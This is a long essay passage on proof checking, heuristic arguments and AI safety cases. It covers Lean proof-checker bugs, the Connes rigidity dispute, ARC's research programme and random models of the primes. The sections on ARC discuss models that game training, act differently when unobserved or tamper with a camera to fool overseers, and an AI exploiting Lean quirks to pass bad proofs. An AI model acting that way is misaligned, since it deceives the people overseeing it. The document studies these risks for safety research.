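Some mathematicians already come close to that standard. In December 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that every smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard smooth sphere. There were two proofs, and only one had a Lean version. Morrison had helped develop the ideas behind the other, and joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense!" Lean accepted only one counterexample, while the papers claim infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

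A reader of a checked proof must still trust the axioms, the rules of inference, the checking program, the computer it runs on and the honesty of whoever reports the result (Pelc 2014, *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*). Pelc doubted that formal derivations could add confidence in practice, since they might be impossibly long. Projects such as Axiom's have largely removed that doubt, but the list still applies.

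The program that checks a proof can have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a short, bogus proof that the proof checker Lean accepted. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The bug did not invalidate the genuine 13-million-line proof that Anthropic had released. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that this proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved placeholders.

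An author can also add an assumption as an extra axiom. Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's forum, judged that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Rute also warned that an AI could exploit quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look good, though this had been rare. One safeguard is a program called comparator, described on a project page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. A person writes the theorem in a short separate file, and comparator confirms that the long proof establishes exactly that statement from the standard axioms.

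No proof checker can confirm that a formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone tries to state the twin prime conjecture as "for every N, there are primes p and q above N that differ by at most 2". Lean would accept a very short proof, because p and q can be the same prime. The proof would be valid, but it would show only that there are infinitely many primes.

### The Connes rigidity dispute

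A dispute in 2026 concerned this gap between code and meaning. From any group, mathematicians can construct an object called its von Neumann algebra, which usually loses much of the information about the group. Alain Connes conjectured that for infinite groups with two technical properties, ICC and property (T), the algebra determines the group. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a disproof with a Lean certificate.

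By mid-September a paper by Nielsen had appeared on PhilArchive, a repository for philosophy papers. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted its abstract, which called the disproof invalid and the conjecture still open. Nielsen had traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's code and claimed two independent reasons why it fails, both checked in Lean. Barring a bug or an added axiom, Lean cannot prove both a statement and its negation. If both sets of code passed, then at least one proved something other than what its author thought. Rerunning Lean would not reveal which, so somebody had to compare the definitions in the code with the intended mathematics.

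OpenAI's announcement came before the objection and does not address it, but other work settled the main question. Zhou (2026) used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to help construct a different pair of groups, and had a draft proof by 27 July. The paper, *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, also explains why this construction and OpenAI's both work. Each builds two groups partly from commutative pieces, and the algebra keeps less of the pieces' structure than the groups do. In OpenAI's basic pair, one group has elements of order four and the other has none, yet their algebras are the same. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras* gives a third counterexample, using different groups again.

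The conjecture is therefore false, contrary to Nielsen's conclusion, and Weisstein lists it as disproved in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*. OpenAI's theorem goes further than Zhou's by giving an infinite family of different groups that share one algebra. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined reviews of all ten results in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*. The only review of this result found the main construction sound, but Zhou's pair does not independently confirm the infinite family.

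Critics can misread a statement too. In one review in the audit, the reviewers thought they had found an error in OpenAI's proof about quantum games. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The reviewers withdrew the objection when they saw the original page.

### Formal guarantees for AI

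Guaranteed safe AI is a research programme that applies the demand for proof to AI safety. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They ask for a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

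For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might require that blood sugar almost never falls below a certain level. The main attraction of the approach is that the verifier would have to cover every situation the equations allow, however rare.

Such a proof may be very hard to find. So far researchers have proved useful properties only of small trained networks. Some true properties may have no proof of practical length, and DeDeo (2024) explains in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* that there are a great many of these if NP and coNP differ. Someone who accepts only proof would have to reject a safe system if its safety were one of these properties.

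The main objection is that people must describe the world and the harm correctly before a proof can begin. If the insulin equations leave out the effect of a fever, the patient may be hurt even though the proof is valid. Like a presumption of independence, the assumption that the equations include everything important is plausible, but a later discovery can overturn it. The Connes dispute suggests that specifications are difficult as well. People disagreed about what the code had proved even though mathematicians had worked with precise definitions of those groups for decades, and harm has no comparable definition.

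A supporter can reply that the world model need not be exact. It can allow for a wide range of responses to insulin, so that the proof holds for any patient within that range. Doctors can also inspect the assumptions one by one. This approach works best for narrow tasks with measurable dangers. For a chatbot that millions of people consult about anything, nobody has written a model of the users or a definition of harm that a proof could use.

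## The case that success in mathematics and physics does not carry over to trained networks

Some critics accept that heuristic arguments have a good record in mathematics and physics, but say it does not carry over to trained networks because they are a different kind of object. Nobody arranged the primes or the molecules of a gas, whereas training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights until its outputs score well. This objection matters for safety cases because, if nobody can write a proof about a chatbot, a heuristic argument may be the best explanation available, and its record elsewhere seems like a reason to accept it. Two of the most detailed critiques come from people who worked at ARC.

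### Do statistics and logic merge?

Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC, which wanted a single formal language for both ordinary proofs and statistical estimates based on the presumption of independence. He left unconvinced, and in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* he explains why he thought proofs and such estimates were separate tools. Chemists and information theorists both study DNA, but that does not mean a grand theory unites their subjects. Similarly, the twin prime estimate uses a little statistics and a little logic, but this does not show that the two belong to one method.

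One of his examples concerns numbers divisible by both 4 and 6. A random whole number is divisible by 4 with probability 1/4 and by 6 with probability 1/6, so independence suggests 1/24 for both. The true figure is 1/12, because any number divisible by 4 or 6 is even. Among even numbers the two probabilities are 1/2 and 1/3, and multiplying them gives the correct figure of 1/6. But proving that they multiply requires showing that a number is divisible by both 4 and 6 exactly when it is divisible by 12, and that gives the answer without statistics.

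ARC's own work shows how hard it is to combine default guesses with proofs. Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator that makes default guesses but never contradicts a proof it has been given. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, Y has a correlation of 0.9 with both X and Z, and nobody has calculated the correlation between X and Z. If the estimator assumes this correlation is zero, it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, which is impossible because an average of squares cannot be negative. A better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. For harder versions of the problem, Christiano and colleagues knew of no fix that a computer could carry out in reasonable time.

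Vaintrob later gave the best reply to his own critique. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson persuaded him that he had missed the role of the no-coincidence principle. If, as this principle holds, every surprising behaviour of a circuit has a reason in its code, a complete account of the reasons has to mix logic with statistics. One part of a circuit might search a range of numbers for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and output 0 unless it finds one. Explaining why it always outputs 0 requires the mathematical fact that there are no counterexamples in that range. Another part might scramble its input into 100 apparently random bits, and the estimate that they are all 0 with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is statistical.

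Vaintrob therefore withdrew the claim that the project could not work, but kept some doubts. He considers the twin prime example largely a distraction, because deep theorems about primes look nothing like the small logical and statistical steps that ARC hopes to combine in a network. He would rather researchers find out which assumptions hold in a particular system. If he is right, the success of the twin prime estimate is weak evidence about any given network, even if ARC's general idea is sound.

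### Matolcsi's obstacles

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in its plan. He then wrote a series of posts about the obstacles, and ARC recommends the series to readers who want to understand the objections. He thinks the most ambitious version of the plan has roughly no chance of working.

Matolcsi's most basic doubt is whether anyone can find the explanations. ARC hopes to train an explanation alongside the network, with an automatic search improving the explanation while gradient descent improves the network. But the search would need a formal language for heuristic arguments, and mathematicians have used such arguments for a very long time without creating one. Matolcsi compares ARC to a team building a bridge across the Atlantic, with some people laying bricks in Liverpool and others planning the road in New York. ARC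 acknowledged the difficulty in an early post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, which offered no simple intuitive reason why the search should be feasible and called this step the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

Timing is another difficulty, because language models spend most of their training learning to predict text before anyone trains them for a particular job. The search would have to produce an explanation of this general ability that could later account for any specific behaviour. If a developer builds on a model it trained years earlier, ARC may have missed the stage of training it needed to observe.

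Matolcsi also asks how to decide what the search should explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that connected the two facts would seem better than one that listed them separately. But a search that rewards such connections could use up its computing budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the reasoning that matters for safety.

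Other facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training text. The full reason involves American political history, which nobody expects to find in the weights. ARC would have to accept the pattern as a brute fact about the data. Matolcsi worries that the search could then treat "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as another brute fact, although this is the behaviour that a safety case needs to explain.

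Christiano replied in the comments in 2026, after returning to ARC, that ARC no longer treats any fact about a pure computation as brute. For example, an explanation of a chess program should predict how much losing its queen lowers its chance of beating a given opponent, and should do so more accurately than playing out a batch of games. Only the data can contain brute facts, and the search should select the simplest ones that suffice. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should look for simpler facts from which the good behaviour follows.

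Christiano also thinks ARC no longer has to limit what it explains. For a network with a trillion parameters, he wants a single explanation of about the same size that captures everything the network has learned. The explanation would omit details that have no structure, and the estimator would work them out when a question required them.

This answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line, but Christiano acknowledges that the new plan looks much more ambitious and that the difficulty has moved to its earlier steps. The plan now requires a complete explanation, which ARC cannot yet give for even the simplest trained networks. The treatment of real-world data has also had less attention than the rest, although Christiano expects ARC will be able to make it work. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the research to judge.

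### Training as a search

The presumption of independence is a sensible default when nothing has made two quantities correlated, but training may do that. Suppose that one in a million networks with random weights contains two parts that happen to interact harmfully. Among a billion such networks, about a thousand will have the flaw. If the flaw raises the score, a search for the highest score may well select one of them, so the one-in-a-million figure is nearly useless for estimating the chance that the selected network is flawed. Gradient descent doesn't test networks one by one, but it also favours whatever raises the score.

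Selection can also work in favour of independence. Cryptographers design hash functions, which scramble data, so that the outputs have no exploitable pattern. Christiano and colleagues treat the steps of one such function, SHA-256, as independent and estimate a 63% chance that some 256-bit input gives an output of all zeros. They would be very surprised if a later argument changed this estimate much. They also note that functions which merely look random usually have structure that an attacker can use, so cryptographers must work hard to remove it. Training, by contrast, builds structure into a network that starts out random.

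At least one researcher at ARC accepts much of this objection. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives personal views and not the organisation's, the researcher says that training has optimised a model's weights to look good to people and "quite possibly to fool us", while nature's parameters have not been optimised this way. The researcher therefore accepts learning about the outside world from samples, but not learning about the model that way. The researcher wants to divide the model's computation into pieces that are too simple to be dangerous alone and cannot conspire with each other. Simplicity is not enough, because a million neurons together might be deceptive even though no single neuron can be. The pieces must also be uncorrelated as far as anyone can tell, and the selection argument gives a reason to doubt that they are.

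Cryptography suggests that the finished weights may not be enough to settle such doubts. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals anything beyond what the program does. If a network's weights hid its workings this well, no efficient study of the weights alone would reveal them. ARC proposes to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. This is reasonable in principle, because the steps that produced a coincidence can explain it. But the same researcher admits in *A Mike's-Eye View* that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure to improve estimates, and would regard continued failure as a serious warning.

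A further problem is a model that games its training. It does whatever training rewards and may behave differently when nobody seems to be checking. ARC often uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. "This AI is competent and wants the camera to show the diamond" explains why the picture always looks right, but it is true both of an AI that protects the diamond and of one that tampers with the camera. An explanation can therefore be accurate about everything people have observed and still leave out what they most need to know, which here is whether the diamond is safe.

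Christiano expects ARC's methods to work even if training reliably produces models that give true answers only when they believe they are in training. He argues in *Returning to ARC* that an explanation of how such a model produces true answers would reveal this condition, so one could predict that its accuracy will fall in use. He concedes that this could fail, since a model might do harm that nobody would notice even after an investigation. ARC has mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection, its idea for catching results that look good but arise for the wrong reasons. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that its author cannot explain how the idea would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

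### Cherry-picked arguments

The person presenting the explanation can also mislead, even without making a false statement. Christiano and colleagues give an example. Let A, B and C each be either +1 or −1. With no further information, the best estimate of A + B + C is 0. Someone then proves that A = 1, and the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

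This can happen by accident, but an interested party can make it happen reliably. If half of 100 such numbers are +1 and half are −1, someone who reveals only the positive ones pushes the estimate to 50, although the sum is 0. A developer who wants to release a model could similarly report only the considerations that lower the estimated risk. A valid proof of the whole claim, by contrast, remains valid no matter who selected it or what they left out.

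Hearing from an opponent does not always help. Suppose that 100 hidden numbers are +2 and 200 are −1, so that the total is again 0. Two debaters, one arguing for a high total and the other for a low one, take turns revealing one number at a time. Each pair of turns raises the estimate by 2 − 1 = 1, so it reaches +100 after 100 turns each. It returns to 0 only if the second debater can then reveal the remaining 100 numbers. Christiano and colleagues construct an infinite version in which the true sum is finite but the estimate grows without limit. They also show that proven upper and lower bounds on the answer don't guarantee that the estimate will settle on a value.

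Christiano and colleagues reply that an estimate is still a reasonable belief if nobody cherry-picked the arguments behind it. Otherwise, a reader has to consider how the arguments were chosen as well as their content. If the reader knows that a developer searched for the most reassuring argument, they should take into account that the developer found nothing stronger. The worst failures also seem to be confined to badly behaved quantities, such as infinite sums whose value depends on a delicate cancellation. Christiano and colleagues say that if the problem affected arbitrary quantities, it would call their whole project into question. Nobody has shown whether the risk from a trained model is one of the badly behaved quantities.

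### Three cruxes

The three views disagree partly about how often careful heuristic arguments fail. Christiano and colleagues predict that mathematicians who thoroughly investigate an unexplained pattern will very probably find a heuristic explanation within months or years, not decades. They doubt that people have forgotten the patterns they could not explain, because such a pattern would be famous. Even if they are right, this is again a record of explaining known results rather than estimating results in advance.

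People also disagree about whether a heuristic argument's failure can be detected in advance, which matters more to defenders of proof than the failure rate. A simple heuristic argument predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, but it has none. The absence of small solutions hints at the failure, since the argument predicts about three with a and b up to a million and gives only a 5% chance of finding none. If failures usually leave such hints, developers can look for them by comparing estimates with test results, though this is harder for a behaviour so rare that no test will produce it. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC claims only that when a heuristic argument fails, a more sophisticated one would explain why. People may find that argument too late.

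The remaining question is whether trained networks resemble the objects on which heuristic arguments have been tested. Christiano thinks networks differ from other computations in size but not in kind. However, the record of heuristic arguments is a selected sample. Christiano and colleagues point out that mathematicians avoid areas where they can prove little, and that number theory flourished because people kept finding interesting things to say about the primes. They use this to explain why proofs succeed so often, but it may also make heuristic arguments look more reliable than they are. Developers choose networks because they are useful, whether or not anyone can analyse them. Someone who thinks this makes networks different in kind could believe that heuristic arguments about primes almost never fail and still reject a safety case that relies on a heuristic argument about a network.

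## Random models of the primes: what they got right and wrong

The primes provide one of the longest records for judging heuristic arguments. Since the 1930s mathematicians have used random models to predict how the primes behave, and they have proved some of the predictions and refuted others. The simplest model is the Cramér model, in which each whole number n from 3 upwards is "prime" with probability 1/log n, independently of the others. Harald Cramér used it to study how far apart consecutive primes can be.

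### The largest gap

Near a large number N, the average gap between primes is about log N. Ford (2018), in *Large gaps in sets of primes and other sequences I*, derives the model's prediction for the largest gap in three steps:

1. The chance that g numbers in a row near N all fail to be "prime" is (1 − 1/log N)^g, or about e^(−g/log N).
2. Such a run could start at about N places below N, so the expected number of runs is about N × e^(−g/log N).
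3. This number is 1 when g = (log N)². If g is 1% larger, the expected number shrinks towards 0 as N grows, and if g is 1% smaller, it grows without limit.

The largest gap up to N should therefore be about (log N)². In 1936 Cramér proved that this holds for his random set with probability 1, and suggested that something similar may hold for the real primes.

Computers have since tabulated the gaps past 10¹⁸. According to *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2023), the largest gap in that range never exceeds 0.9206 × (log x)². The record ratio comes from a gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371, where (log x)² is about 1,230. A slightly finer calculation takes into account that a gap has to start at a prime, which leaves about x/log x starting places up to x instead of x. It predicts a largest gap of log x × (log x − log log x), or about 1,105 here,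 so the real gap is only about 2% longer.

The model also predicts the sizes of ordinary gaps well. It implies that a fraction e^(−C) of gaps are at least C times the average, so about 5% should be at least three times the average. *Long gaps between primes* (Ford, Green and colleagues, 2014) reports that the primes up to 4 × 10¹⁸ match this closely, except among the very longest gaps, where there is little data.

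Proofs are far behind the model's predictions. The best upper bound on prime gaps in 2014 was a constant times x^0.525. Cramér had shown that the Riemann hypothesis would lower this to a constant times √x × log x, and the proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 made his bound a theorem. But at 10¹⁸, √x alone is a billion, while (log x)² is only 1,718. As for lower bounds, Ford and colleagues proved that the largest gap exceeds the average by a factor that grows without limit, though extremely slowly. Their method looks for long runs of numbers that each have a small prime factor. If a conjecture by Helmut Maier and Carl Pomerance is right, this method can never prove the existence of gaps much longer than log x × (log log x)².

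### Maier's theorem

Mathematicians always knew that the Cramér model ignores divisibility. Half of its large "primes" are even, for example, and the twin prime estimate needed a correction for the same reason. In 1985 Maier proved that the model is also wrong about longer stretches of numbers. For about 50 years, mathematicians had generally believed it would be right about them, according to *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes* (Pintz, 2007).

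Maier's theorem concerns the numbers between x and x + (log x)^A, where A is fixed. With A = 3 and x = 10¹⁸, that is a stretch of about 71,000 numbers. For any A above 2, the model predicts that every such stretch contains about (log x)^(A−1) primes, with a percentage error that tends to zero as x grows. Maier proved that, however large x gets, some stretches contain at least a fixed percentage more primes than predicted, and others at least a fixed percentage fewer.

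The cause is the sieve, the process of crossing out multiples of 2, 3, 5 and so on. Suppose we cross out the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7. The pattern repeats every 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 numbers, of which 48 survive, so ten consecutive numbers contain about 2.3 survivors on average. But the ten numbers after any multiple of 210 contain only one survivor, the first. Each number from 2 to 10 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and adding it to a multiple of 210 gives a number divisible by the same prime.

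A weaker version of this effect persists in longer stretches. In 1937 A. A. Buchstab worked out how many numbers remain in the stretch just after zero when one crosses out the multiples of every prime up to z. If the stretch's length is a fixed power of z, the count differs from the average by a fixed factor, which is above 1 for some powers and below 1 for others. The same surplus or shortage recurs after each multiple of the product of those primes. Patrick Gallagher proved that the primes are spread evenly among the remaining numbers when one averages over many such places, so stretches with too few remaining numbers tend to have too few primes.

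Pintz points out that someone could have predicted this decades earlier by correcting the Cramér model for small primes and applying Buchstab's result. This failure is more worrying than the one with neighbouring primes, because experts knew what the model left out but misjudged how far the effects of the omission reached.

The stretches where the Cramér model fails are very rare. Atle Selberg showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the model's count of primes is accurate for almost every x as long as the stretch is much longer than (log x)².

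### Repairing the model

In 1995 Andrew Granville published a corrected model that rules out every number with a prime factor below roughly log x and gives the remaining numbers a higher chance of being "prime" to compensate. It agrees with Maier's theorem and with the corrected count of twin primes.

It also predicts longer gaps. A stretch of about (log x)² numbers that starts at a multiple of all the small primes has about 11% fewer candidates than a typical stretch, so it is more likely to contain no "primes". The largest gap should therefore be at least 2e^(−γ) × (log x)², where γ is Euler's constant, 0.5772... This is about 1.1229 × (log x)², compared with (log x)² in Cramér's prediction.

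We can't yet tell from the computed gaps which constant is right, because the record ratio of 0.9206 is below both. The finer version of Cramér's formula fits the data very well, although most specialists would now expect it to fail eventually. A good fit up to 10¹⁸ is weak evidence for the formula because the competing predictions differ by terms that shrink so slowly.

Pintz found a second contradiction, in the number of primes up to x. The standard estimate is li(x), roughly the sum of 1/log t over the integers t from 2 to x. In the Cramér model, the count typically differs from li(x) by about √(x/log x), much as the number of heads in many coin tosses differs from half the number of tosses. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, the real count typically differs by at most a constant times √x/log x, which is smaller by a factor of √(log x). The primes are more regular than the model predicts;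 up to 100 million, for instance, li(x) is too high by 754, while the random count would typically be off by about 2,300.

The model contradicts the real primes whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true. If it is true, the real error is typically smaller than the model predicts, and if it is false, the error is sometimes far larger. Cramér himself established the first case in 1920, about 15 years before he proposed his model.

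Granville's correction does not remove this problem. Pintz considered every model that first selects a set of candidates and then labels each one "prime" or not, independently at random. Every such model has too much random variation unless nearly all the candidates are actually prime. A realistic model has to make the labels depend on each other.

Banks and colleagues built a random model of the primes based on the sieve. The real sieve removes the numbers that leave remainder 0 when divided by 2, 3, 5 and so on. Their model removes one randomly chosen remainder for each prime, so when dividing by 3 it might remove the numbers that leave remainder 2. Since each choice affects many numbers, the numbers do not survive independently of one another.

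The model needs one adjustment, which is to sieve up to about n^0.56 instead of √n. The real sieve can stop at √n to find the primes near n, but a random sieve that stopped there would leave about 12% too many numbers. Hardy and Littlewood already knew of this mismatch and took it as a reason to distrust such arguments, remarking that "Probability is not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics."

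Banks and colleagues proved that their random set satisfies versions of the Riemann hypothesis and of Hardy and Littlewood's formula for clusters of primes. Its largest gap up to x is at least about 1.1229 × (log x)², in line with Granville's prediction. The gap could be somewhat larger, depending on an unsolved problem about how few numbers in an interval can survive a sieve. They also showed that the ratio of this gap to (log x)² would have no upper limit if certain functions related to the primes had "exceptional zeros". The 2026 proof rules out such zeros, which removes one reason to expect much longer gaps but does not solve the sieve problem.

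### The Riemann hypothesis and the Mertens conjecture

A different random model predicts the Riemann hypothesis. The argument is usually named after the French mathematician Arnaud Denjoy. It starts from a function μ(n), which is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise, μ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(7) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. Let M(x) be the sum of μ(n) for all n up to x.

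If the signs behaved like coin tosses, M(x) would be like a random walk, the position of someone who takes each step left or right at random. After x steps, the walker is typically about √x from the start. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to |M(x)| being at most a constant times x^(1/2 + ε) for every ε > 0, where the constant may depend on ε. A random walk satisfies this bound with probability 1, which is a heuristic reason to expect the hypothesis to be true.

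On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Two programs, one of them comparator, confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) explains that the proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which concerns primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as those of the form 4n + 1.

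The random walk model agrees with the Riemann hypothesis, but it deserves limited credit for this because mathematicians had other reasons to believe the hypothesis, including a check of the first billion or so zeros of the zeta function by 1985. A harder test is the Mertens conjecture, which says that |M(x)| is always less than √x for x above 1. The conjecture would imply the Riemann hypothesis, but the model predicts that the conjecture is false, because a random walk repeatedly exceeds √x by a factor that slowly grows without limit.

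But the numerical evidence supported the Mertens conjecture, that |M(x)| stays below √x for x above 1. In 1897 Franz Mertens tabulated M(x) up to 10,000 and called the conjecture "very probable". Robert von Sterneck continued the calculations to 5 million and proposed a stronger version, that |M(x)| stays below half of √x once x is above 200. This first fails at x = 7,725,030,629, where M(x) is 43,947 and half of √x is just over 43,946. Pólya's conjecture, about a similar sum, also held in every case anyone had tried before it turned out to be false.

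Specialists doubted the Mertens conjecture mainly because of a more detailed heuristic argument. M(x)/√x is roughly a sum of infinitely many waves, whose frequencies come from the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. A. E. Ingham observed that if the frequencies are arithmetically unrelated, more and more of the waves will eventually line up, and the sum will exceed any bound. Nobody could think of a reason for the frequencies to be related, so most experts presumed they weren't.

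In 1985 *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* proved them right about the conjecture. Odlyzko and te Riele computed the first 2,000 zeros to about 100 digits and used a new algorithm to find a point where many of the waves nearly line up. It follows that M(x) both exceeds 1.06 × √x and falls below −1.009 × √x infinitely often. The proof does not identify any such x, and they suspected there is none below 10²⁰ or perhaps even 10³⁰. On this question, a heuristic argument was a better guide than all the values of M(x) that anyone could compute.

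The random walk model is less reliable for predicting how large M(x) grows. I. J. Good and R. F. Churchhouse used it to predict that the peaks grow like √(x log log x). Odlyzko and te Riele considered this questionable, because the zeros of the zeta function determine M(x) and need not produce the same peaks as coin tosses. When they wrote, nobody had even proved that M(x)/√x is unbounded.

### Biases that the simple model misses

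The Cramér model treats primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 the same as primes that leave remainder 3, so each class should be ahead about half the time as one counts upwards. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that the primes with remainder 3 seem to be ahead much more often. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the lead changes infinitely often, but his result doesn't determine how long each class holds it.

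Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak answered that question in 1994. They used logarithmic density, which gives each x a weight of 1/x, so that the numbers from 1,000 to 10,000 count as much as those from 1 million to 10 million. By this measure, the primes with remainder 3 are ahead 99.59% of the time. *Prime Number Races* gives a similar figure, 99.90%, for how often the primes with remainder 2 lead those with remainder 1 when dividing by 3.

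The estimate li(x) is also biased. In the Cramér model, the number of primes up to x is above li(x) about as often as below it. For the real primes, *Primes in prime number races* (Lichtman, Martin and Pomerance, 2018) quotes a logarithmic density of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in four million, for the numbers x at which the count is above li(x).

Both biases come from the squares of primes. The formula that links the primes to the zeros counts each prime as 1, each square of a prime as 1/2, and higher powers as less. This weighted count has neither bias. The square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so primes with that remainder must be slightly scarcer to compensate. Similarly, li(x) estimates the weighted count, so it tends to exceed the number of primes up to x by about half the number of primes up to √x. For x = 100 million, that is half of 1,229, or about 615,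 which accounts for most of the actual excess of 754.

These biases are tiny compared with the number of primes. They dominate the races only because the real counts fluctuate so little. In the Cramér model, random variation would be much larger than the biases.

The densities depend on two assumptions. The first is the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which the 2026 proof established. The second is linear independence, the assumption that the positions of the zeros have no arithmetical relations with each other. Experts doubted the Mertens conjecture because they presumed much the same thing. The 2026 proof does not cover linear independence, so the 99.59% figure is still conditional on it.

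A version of Chebyshev's bias can now be proved from the generalized Riemann hypothesis alone, without assuming linear independence. Hayani (2025), in *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence*, gave each prime p a weight of 1/√p, which reduces the influence of large primes. Under the hypothesis, the primes with remainder 3 then have the greater total weight for all x outside a set of density zero. Arshay Sheth independently proved a similar result. The hypothesis remains unproved, and the result concerns a weighted race, not the one Chebyshev observed.

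In 2016 Robert Lemke Oliver and Kannan Soundararajan described a larger bias in the last digits of consecutive primes. Among the first 100 million primes, a prime ending in 1 is followed by another ending in 1 only about 18% of the time. If the last digits of consecutive primes were independent, this would happen about 25% of the time, because every prime beyond 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and each digit is about equally common.

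Part of the shortfall arises because the numbers ending in 3, 7 and 9 come between one number ending in 1 and the next, so each is more likely to be the next prime. A model that removes multiples of 2 and 5 and treats the remaining numbers as independent gives about 20%. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan explained the full pattern with Hardy and Littlewood's 1923 formula for clusters of primes, which also accounts for divisibility by 3 and larger primes. Their calculation predicts that the bias fades very slowly as the primes grow. The effect could have been explained this way long before anyone drew attention to it.

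### Two conjectures that cannot both be true

Hardy and Littlewood made two conjectures in 1923 that conflict with each other, and the conflict shows how a sound heuristic argument can be used to challenge a weak one. The first conjecture says that every pattern of spacings between numbers occurs among the primes infinitely often, unless divisibility rules it out. The second says that no later run of k consecutive numbers contains more primes than the first k numbers.

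To test whether the two conjectures conflict, Hensley and Richards looked for a pattern that fits into a stretch of k numbers, has more members than there are primes up to k, and is not ruled out by divisibility. If the first conjecture is true, the members of such a pattern are all prime at once infinitely often. Some later stretch of k numbers then contains more primes than the first k numbers, which contradicts the second conjecture.

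Hensley and Richards found such patterns by using negative numbers. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but the 95 primes up to 500 and their negatives make 190 numbers in a stretch of almost the same length. Divisibility still rules this pattern out, so some of the small primes have to be removed. Hensley and Richards proved that when the stretch is long enough, the remaining numbers still outnumber the primes up to that length. Later searches found a pattern of 447 numbers within 3,159 consecutive numbers, one more than the number of primes up to 3,159.

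Hardy and Littlewood had based the second conjecture on an examination of the primes below 200. The conjecture is about the most crowded stretch of numbers, so the thinning out of the primes, which is a good guide to typical stretches, may make it seem more plausible than it is. This construction works because primes thin out, since two short stretches near zero contain more primes than one long stretch.

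### Scores

The table shows the four grades for each prediction. A dash means that the grade does not apply or that there is too little evidence to give one.

| Prediction | Yes or no | Growth rate | Constant | Extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap is about (log x)² (Cramér) | Right that gaps far exceed the average | Fits computed gaps, unproved | 1, probably too low | Fits so far, unproved |
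| Short stretches contain the expected number of primes (Cramér) | Right for almost all | Right for almost all | Right for almost all | Wrong |
| The prime count stays within about √x of li(x) (Cramér) | Right | Slightly too large | – | – |
| M(x) behaves like a random walk (Denjoy) | Right on the Riemann hypothesis and on Mertens | Right to within small powers of x | – | Doubtful |
| Remainders 1 and 3 lead equally often (Cramér) | Right that the lead keeps changing | – | 50%, against 99.59% if linear independence holds | – |
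| The count is above li(x) half the time (Cramér) | Right that it is sometimes above | – | 50%, against 0.000026% if linear independence holds | – |
| A prime ending in 1 follows another 25% of the time | – | – | About 18% in the range checked; the limit is unproved | – |
| No later stretch beats the first k numbers (Hardy and Littlewood) | Wrong if their first conjecture is true | – | – | Wrong if their first conjecture is true |
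| Corrected count of twin primes | Infinitely many, unproved | Fits counts, unproved | Fits counts, unproved | – |

The random models did best on yes-or-no questions and typical behaviour, and their clearest proved failure concerns extreme cases. Each failed argument had left out divisibility by small primes, the squares of primes or the dependence between numbers. Mathematicians usually identified the omission only after a proof or computation had shown that something was wrong.

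### Twin primes in late 2026

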